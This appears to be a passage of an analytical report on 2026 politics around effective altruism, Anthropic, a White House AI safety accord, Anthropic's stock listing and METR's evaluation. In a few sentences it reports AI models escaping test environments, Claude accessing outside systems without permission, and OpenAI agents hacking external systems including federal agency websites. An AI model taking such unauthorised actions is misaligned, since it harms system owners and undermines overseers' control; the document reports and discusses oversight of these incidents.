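Trump's allies had attacked effective altruism (EA) before. In November 2025, David Sacks blamed distrust of AI on a network of EA billionaires (Fortune, 2025). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric" when he punished Anthropic in February 2026. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) nevertheless thinks a Defense Department post on X started the feud.

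A post from the account of the Pentagon's chief technology officer read "Americanism, not effective altruism," and added that the United States would "continue to be AI DOMINANT!" Emil Michael, the under secretary who had quarrelled with Anthropic over its military contract, held that title. The post did not mention Anthropic. The number in the post's web address shows that it went up shortly after midday in Washington on 14 September, the day Trump called Amodei a pretend "perfect little angel".

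About five hours later, the same account shared a Fox News interview in which Michael said that EA and the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Three days later, Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Much of the department's apparent view of moral philosophy therefore came from the office of one official who had his own history with Anthropic.

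The memo that began circulating in the White House in the week of 21 September targeted Dario Amodei more directly. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it, report that a Trump political adviser who does not work for the White House wrote it. The adviser claimed that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the EA network. Daniela's husband once led a philanthropy that paid for AI safety work. The adviser called these connections "The Anthropic knot".

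Elsewhere in the memo, the adviser accused effective altruism of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", and brought up abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds". Curi and Caputo point out that the memo did not directly tie these ideas to Amodei. It also mentioned Bankman-Fried without linking him to the ideas. A busy reader in the White House could still have concluded that Amodei held all these views.

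By 27 September, shortly before Trump was due to have dinner with Amodei, Amodei's opponents were sending the White House a second document. Its origin was unclear, but it was not an internal White House paper. *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner* (Curi, 2026) describes a brief about loyalty. Whoever wrote it apparently expected Trump to care more about disloyalty than about shrimp welfare. It accused Amodei of "deep Democratic ties" and "a long record of attacking Trump", and answered his forecast about job losses with "WRONG!", in imitation of the president's posts.

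### One movement behind the warnings and the company

Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, made the most developed public version of the charge in an essay for The Free Press on 14 September. Sankar (2026), in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, calls EA "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and writes that its ideas and money run through the institutions that build AI and those that want to govern it. He compares its followers to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims special insight into the future and the right to make everyone else comply. Kanchwala (2026), in *'Attempted Coup'*, adds that he used Bankman-Fried as a warning that EA's language can hide self-interest. (Palantir sells AI software to the military, so Sankar has interests here too.)

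The argument is stronger without the reference to Lenin. A few rich donors who shared a philosophy paid people to study whether AI could destroy humanity. The jobs attracted people who already thought it could. Some of them went on to work at AI companies, including Anthropic, and others joined the nonprofits that test models and advise governments. An Anthropic researcher, an outside evaluator and a policy expert who all give the same warning may therefore have learned it in the same place, even though they seem independent to the public. If governments adopted Amodei's plan, unelected people from this circle could end up inspecting every leading AI company.

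How much this matters depends on how independent the experts are. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is gravely dangerous, and believes an expert is twice as likely to raise the alarm if that is true as if it is false. If five experts raise the alarm independently, the person should raise that estimate to 78%. If four of them are just repeating the first, it should rise to only 18%.

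Kanchwala illustrates how small the field is with the example of Josh Engels, who left safety work at Google DeepMind to join METR, the evaluator Amodei prefers. People who move between a few employers and read each other's work are not fully independent witnesses, though this move doesn't make Engels an effective altruist.

### The links on record

Anthropic has many real ties to the movement. Time magazine found "deep EA ties" among the company's early staff and funders, according to Scribner. The most embarrassing funder was Bankman-Fried, whose company put about $500 million into Anthropic in 2022. Strom (2026) even ran under the headline *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*. The financial claim has some basis, but FTX's administrators sold the shares in 2024 to repay its creditors, so the investment gives him no influence over the company now.

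Amodei's own connection to effective altruism predates Anthropic. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP article published by eNCA, describes him as a key figure in the movement's early days who now distances himself from it. His sister is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading proponent of EA who used to run Open Philanthropy. When Open Philanthropy announced its 2017 grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Fortune (2025) reported in February 2025 that Anthropic had hired Karnofsky the previous month, without announcing it, to help with its safety strategy.

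Zachary Robinson, who runs the movement's main organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism, was one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is an independent body that chooses some of the company's directors.

Anthropic's leaders have responded with short denials. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee who helps write the document of values that guides Claude, said EA was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has told interviewers that he isn't a member of the movement. He also told the Wall Street Journal that neither wokeness nor opposition to it had anything to do with Anthropic's aims, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration*.

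These denials are only about what people call themselves today, while the critics are mostly describing where the company came from. Someone can honestly reject the label after years of working with the movement's founders and funders. Anthropic would probably have been more convincing if it had acknowledged that many of its early people came out of EA and explained what had changed.

But Anthropic's roots in effective altruism do not show that it serves the movement. Its critics would need to name decisions it made for the movement's sake that a careful company without these ties would not have made. The reported parts of the memo include no such decisions. Anthropic accepted nearly all of the military's uses of Claude, took a large investment from Amazon and builds some of the most powerful AI in the world, which many people in the movement think nobody should be doing yet.

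### Critics outside Trump's circle

EA has critics beyond Trump's supporters. A Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous". On the left, Gyauch-Lewis argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified their wealth. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) criticizes the movement for giving more and more of its money to other effective altruists.

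Émile P. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, agrees with the White House memo about Anthropic's origins. Torres, who considers EA a dangerous cult, calls the company "basically an EA organization" and expected its stock market listing to send billions of dollars to the movement. The amount depends on what shareholders do with their money, but early employees who share EA's ideas would certainly have a lot to give away.

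Other critics object more to the movement's claims and priorities than to its power. Elizabeth Scharpf, an economist trained in international development, points out that effective altruists did not invent cost-effective philanthropy. In *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, Scharpf (2026) accuses the technology industry of using the movement to look virtuous. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies the effects of automated systems, takes long-term risks seriously but thinks superintelligence gets too much attention when existing models urgently need regulation.

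In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Connor Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists are now too entangled with the AI industry, and too willing to let machines take over from people, to be trusted to hold the companies back. Sankar, by contrast, fears that effective altruists will take AI away from ordinary people. Effective altruists' links to Anthropic support Williams's view at least as well as Sankar's, because people with jobs and shares in an AI company have good reason to want it to keep growing.

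### How effective altruists replied

Robinson attributed some of the hostility to misunderstanding, telling AFP that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". He accepted that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but said global health and development had received much more money for many years. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought it was good that EA had no leader, even though its story sometimes goes untold as a result.

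In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) complains that people are judging the movement by its loudest minority. She became interested in effective altruism while working as a diplomat in west Africa, and she points to the movement's support for malaria nets and cheaper housing. She writes that many members, including some who work on AI safety, do not believe that AI will kill everyone.

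These replies answer the memo's caricature well but don't address Sankar's better point. A movement can spend most of its money on malaria and still dominate AI safety, because AI safety was a tiny field for years and needed very little money. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended the movement's New York conference in October, meant to praise EA when he told AFP that without its "pioneers" nobody would take the issue very seriously even today, but his remark is also some evidence for Sankar's point.

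### Do the ties make the warnings less credible?

Ties to EA don't show that the warnings are false, because people can learn something true from a movement with strange ideas. But the ties do weaken one reason for believing the warnings, which is that so many experts agree. A sceptic could reasonably ignore everyone with a connection to EA and see what support for the warnings remains.

Calls to slow or restrict AI also come from outside effective altruism. Sam Altman called for a slowdown and has little reason to help the movement, since two of the four directors who briefly removed him from OpenAI in 2023 had ties to it, although OpenAI had taken Open Philanthropy's money years before. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who has no comparable ties, also supported a slowdown. Elon Musk's case is less clear, since he once praised a book by MacAskill. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to warn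 about AI, is not part of the movement, and neither is Steve Bannon, who wants restrictions on the technology. Kanchwala also mentions the historian Niall Ferguson among recent writers on the risk of an AI catastrophe.

Sankar could answer that these people may have got the idea indirectly from effective altruists. Some probably did, since the movement helped make the subject respectable. But Altman and Hassabis can see what their own unreleased models do, and a slowdown could cost both their companies money. They are therefore more credible than people who have only read the arguments.

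The evidence from real incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, depends even less on who belongs to the effective altruism movement. Singer argues that such attacks prove the movement right, because it warned a decade ago that AI might not do what people wanted. The attacks support that warning much better than they support the predictions of extinction, which the White House finds easiest to mock.

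The ties matter more for deciding who should carry out Amodei's plan. Governments could reduce the problem by choosing evaluators with different backgrounds, making them disclose their funding and investments, and giving the final decision to public officials. They could do all of this without settling whether effective altruists are right about AI.

### Why Trump's allies chose Amodei

Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on AI safety. One source close to the administration called him the embodiment of a "globalist approach to innovation" at odds with Trump's America First agenda. Many around Trump also think Anthropic employs too many Biden-era liberals and odd Californians. Months before the memo, Anthropic staff asked whether Amodei could meet Trump. A senior official said the White House discouraged the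 idea because "Dario's a little too weird" for the president.

Trump's allies used these attacks to push back on the safety warnings during the midterm campaign. After Amodei's two public fights with the administration, they associated those warnings most with him. This helps explain why they made him the face of the "doomers" even though Altman, Hassabis and Musk had also called for a slowdown.

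Effective altruism made Anthropic easier to attack. In a 2024 survey cited by Forlini, 70% of the movement's members leaned left, about three-quarters were white, more than two-thirds were men, and the average age was 32. Forlini thinks opponents of regulation were using the culture war to discredit the wider fear of AI before it could lead to legislation. If voters came to associate that fear with rich young radicals concerned about shrimp welfare, the administration would not have to argue about whether companies can control their models.

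This motive does not make the memo's facts wrong, any more than Anthropic's roots in EA make its warnings wrong. The campaign doesn't seem to have reassured many people. Forlini cites a September Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. She thinks feeling against AI had grown since the attacks began, though one poll cannot show that the attacks caused this. In November, Robinson told AFP that people were "curious to learn about us now" and that the movement was growing again.

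Conservative criticism of EA continued after the midterms, which suggests that some of the hostility was sincere. On 6 December, more than a month after the vote, the conservative site Townhall published a column by Billy Atwell (2026), *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism*.

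## The White House dinner and relations up to December 2026

In the week of 21 September, Altman, Google's Sundar Pichai and other technology executives joined Trump at a state dinner, which Amodei missed because of a scheduling conflict. Trump then personally invited Amodei to a private dinner at the White House, a source told Axios. The invitation came less than two weeks after Trump mocked Amodei for pretending to be a "perfect little angel". White House officials had discouraged a meeting between the two men months earlier.

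On Sunday 27 September, a few hours before the dinner, Trump summed up his view of AI as "Let's go and let's win" (Constantin, 2026). That evening he told reporters at Joint Base Andrews, outside Washington, that he was meeting Amodei at 10 p.m., Finley reported. Anthropic had lost in the appeals court two days earlier. A White House official told Axios that America would lead the world in "Super Intelligence", Trump's new name for AI, "while protecting American consumers".

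CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* confirmed that the dinner took place. The Washington Post, quoted in Goddard's *Trump Dined with the Anthropic CEO* (2026), called it the first one-on-one meeting between Trump and Amodei. The two had previously met in larger groups, including at the G7 lunch in June.

Little is known about the conversation, but neither man seems to have persuaded the other. Two days later, Amodei was still raising safety concerns at the White House and Trump still opposed new rules. Amodei told reporters that day that everyone needed to work together to win the AI race and "win safely", adding the word "safely" to Trump's slogan.

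Trump and Amodei both had practical reasons to meet. Trump was about to host the leaders of the AI industry, and any agreement on safety would have looked weak without the executive most associated with it. Amodei was preparing a very large share sale, and investors knew that the government had taken his best models offline in June. Axios called a private meeting with Trump "priceless for any company".

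### The lunch with AI leaders

Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson hosted the larger meeting on Tuesday 29 September. Johnson had said its aim was to find a balance between innovation and oversight, according to KSL's *Trump's AI meeting with tech CEOs to focus on finding balance*. Trump had already said that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, as ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026) reported.

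Isenstadt and Curi (2026) obtained the guest list and published it in *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch*. The list had 31 names, including the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as Elon Musk and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman, because Altman was speaking at the company's annual conference in San Francisco.

Several guests had played a part in Anthropic's troubles that year, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, David Sacks and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. The guest list included nobody from the Pentagon, Anthropic's most persistent opponent in the government, and nobody from METR or any other organisation that tests AI models independently.

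After the lunch, Trump praised the "unbelievable feeling in this room" and said the executives "want to do the right things". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI* that Trump told reporters the executives believed in "tremendous self-regulation" and that the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation. A chief executive who was there said Amodei had raised safety concerns during the talks. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, had said on his way in that the industry must own up to the risks it already knew about.

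### What the six companies signed

The meeting produced a short document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed it, as did Pichai, Brockman, Musk, Huang and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended the lunch, but his company was not one of the six signatories. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

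1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
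4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

Trump compared the accord to "a constitution" and called it "morally binding", but it imposes no new legal duties. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found no enforcement mechanism. A company that broke the accord would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. After June, Anthropic had good reason to take the risk of his anger seriously, but that risk depends entirely on what he happens to care about.

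The accord is nevertheless hard to reconcile with Trump's September posts. He signed it fifteen days after calling AI danger a hoax, and it asked companies to monitor whether their models do what people want and to keep the models from breaking into other people's computers. Three of the signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had reported cases in which their models got out of a test environment. Anthropic had disclosed four cases of Claude accessing outside systems without permission.

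That day's news also made self-policing hard to defend. The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI had admitted over the weekend that its agents had also accessed the websites of three federal agencies, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026). The accord's fourth layer is meant for this sort of failure, since an employee's warning could reach directors who do not run the company day to day. It would help only if those directors were willing to overrule the chief executive.

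### How much of Amodei's plan survived

The accord was Zuckerberg's idea. A source cited by Gold (2026) in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* said he began thinking about it at the state dinner Amodei had missed. Even so, the accord's third layer resembles the outside evaluation in the first step of Amodei's plan.

The accord's version is weaker, because an auditor who visited once a year and reported privately to the board could satisfy it. Trump seemed doubtful about outsiders, telling reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. Amodei's embedded evaluators address that difficulty, since people who work alongside a company's researchers for months can learn how its systems behave.

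The reported terms omit the other two steps. They don't limit how fast companies may improve their models or commit the United States to seek such a limit with other countries. The promise of regular meetings may still be useful, because the Justice Department would find it awkward to bring an antitrust case over meetings the president had endorsed. His endorsement would not stop customers from suing, as four had already done.

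Amodei signed the accord but told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Zuckerberg also called it "a start". Sacks wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the job done. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks.

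By signing the accord, Amodei helped Trump present self-regulation as an answer to the warnings Amodei himself had given. But refusing would not have produced a law, and it would probably have restarted the quarrel weeks before the share sale. The accord also publicly commits Google, Meta and xAI to outside evaluation, so Amodei can hold his competitors to it. This was a modest gain for Anthropic, which had got nothing from the administration on evaluators two weeks earlier.

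Trump also signed an executive order that day requiring federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and asked Congress to put the change into law. He had argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The new name will cause confusion with the hypothetical superintelligence that worries researchers. For example, a proposal to ban superintelligence would seem to cover chatbots if the government used the same term for them.

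### October to early December

The dinner did not help Anthropic at the Pentagon, which had reportedly stopped using its products by 5 October, eight days after the dinner. On 20 November, the company was still waiting to learn whether the full appeals court would rehear its case. The Pentagon and the rest of the government had been visibly split over Anthropic since April, and they remained split after the September attacks.

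Trump's language softened somewhat. After his talks with Xi Jinping in November, he spoke approvingly of "guardrails", a word he had scornfully put in quotation marks in September. In domestic policy he continued to favor self-regulation, and the bills in Congress that would have gone further did not become law.

Amodei didn't change his position either. In November, after dining with Trump and signing his accord, he published his second essay on pacing, which called for legislation that Trump was unwilling to support. Trump has tolerated this so far. If that lasts, it would be a change, since the June truce ended when Amodei made a similar request.

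### The stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company sold 980 million of them at $83 each and raised about $81 billion, the most ever raised in an initial public offering. The shares rose 17% on the first day, which valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its share sale, which leaked in late September, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", the kind of danger that Trump had called a hoax. The warning is weaker evidence of what the company believes than it may appear, because lawyers include even remote risks in a prospectus to protect the company from lawsuits.

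The prospectus also mentioned "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it is unclear which laws apply when a chatbot causes harm. This is partly because Congress has not passed an AI law and Trump opposes one. His opposition to a law may worry investors more than his insults do.

### Did the attacks cost Anthropic anything?

The successful listing doesn't show that Trump's attacks did no damage. Investors wanted the shares at that price, but they might have paid more if he had never mentioned the company.

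Trump's hostility could also have lowered Anthropic's value without preventing a record offering. At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion. If his hostility had cut that by 5%, shareholders would have lost about $75 billion, nearly as much as the whole sale raised. The first-day rise is even weaker evidence of the attacks' effect, because Anthropic and its banks set the $83 price two months after the attacks, and that price probably already included any discount for political risk.

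Economists usually measure the effect of bad news by comparing a company's share price just before and just after it. They cannot do this for Anthropic, because its shares were not trading on 14 September. Later prices are too unstable to use instead. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, according to Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026). By 4 December they were about 45% above it, although Trump's policy had hardly changed in between.

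Anthropic's stock market listing is consistent with Trump's attacks having done some damage. The company listed about five weeks later than it had reportedly planned in early September, at an offer price that valued it about a quarter below the nearly $2 trillion then expected. But its finances would have given investors reason to hesitate even without the attacks. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026) that revenue had grown 47% over the previous quarter, after growing 144% the quarter before. Anthropic also had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, and had committed to about $895 billion in future spending.

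The third quarter ended 16 days after Trump's posts, too soon for its figures to show how the attacks affected customers. Anthropic depends little on the military work it lost. Its Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $25 million a quarter, which would have added about 0.15% to its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. The designation could do more harm by frightening away other customers, but Anthropic's rapid growth suggests that few left. That damage began in February, so it should not be counted as an effect of the September attacks.

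The attacks may have helped Anthropic. Amodei got a private dinner with the president, which his staff had previously failed to arrange, and a seat at the lunch where the industry agreed on its accord. He might have got both without being insulted, but nothing suggests that Trump's words seriously harmed the business.

Trump's attacks probably did more harm to the proposal. By 14 September the leading developers had been publicly endorsing a slowdown for two days. After Trump's posts, an executive who repeated the endorsement risked being the next one he named, and by the end of the month the developers' joint position had become an accord that didn't mention the pace of development. The consumer lawsuit and the companies' competing interests also contributed to this change.

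### What became of the evaluators

Amodei had promised outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic's work, whatever its competitors did. The best evidence that the company acted on this promise is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic had given METR internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

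METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. METR depends on Anthropic for access, so correcting the company publicly showed some independence, which critics of Amodei's plan had doubted it would have.

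Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up their AI research too. That reason is plausible, but the public was left with METR's conclusion and little of the evidence for it, and Anthropic decided what to withhold. By early December, Anthropic had kept part of its promise, but an assessment based on internal data falls short of the permanent presence Amodei had described.

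Five days after METR's report, Anthropic amended its filing for investors to say it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. The threshold applies if the company either observes a large speed-up or expects one. Anthropic said it based this on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It was therefore telling investors that recursive self-improvement, which Amodei wanted to slow, was likely to get faster at Anthropic.

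### Whether anyone slowed down

By early December the leading companies had announced no joint limit on the pace of AI development. METR's estimate suggests there was no slowdown up to October, at least at Anthropic. The estimate covers only the first weeks after Amodei's essay, and a slowdown would take time to show up in finished models. But Anthropic expected faster progress, so a slowdown was unlikely to be under way. METR's estimate would also help the companies defend themselves against the consumer lawsuit.

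OpenAI came closest to holding back. The day before the White House lunch, it announced that it was cancelling the release of its latest model. Altman also said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". These were one company's decisions, and they did not lead to lasting general restraint. On the day of the lunch, OpenAI presented a range of new products meant to make its AI more persistent and independent, Basu reported. By December it had released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

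The companies also had not agreed on how to measure what they would be slowing. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, addressed this problem in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The simplest measure is the amount of computing used to train a model, which regulators can count. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, and Amodei's June proposal also relied on computing power.

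Kaplan reported that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations. Better algorithms, rather than more computing power, had produced most of the recent gains in capability. A rule based on Biden's threshold would therefore not cover most of the models Amodei is worried about, and a limit on computing power would slow progress much less than it appeared to. Kaplan still thinks computing power is "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so restricting it would have some effect. But limiting the rate of progress would require measuring what models can do, and Anthropic was still working out how to do that three months after Amodei's essay.
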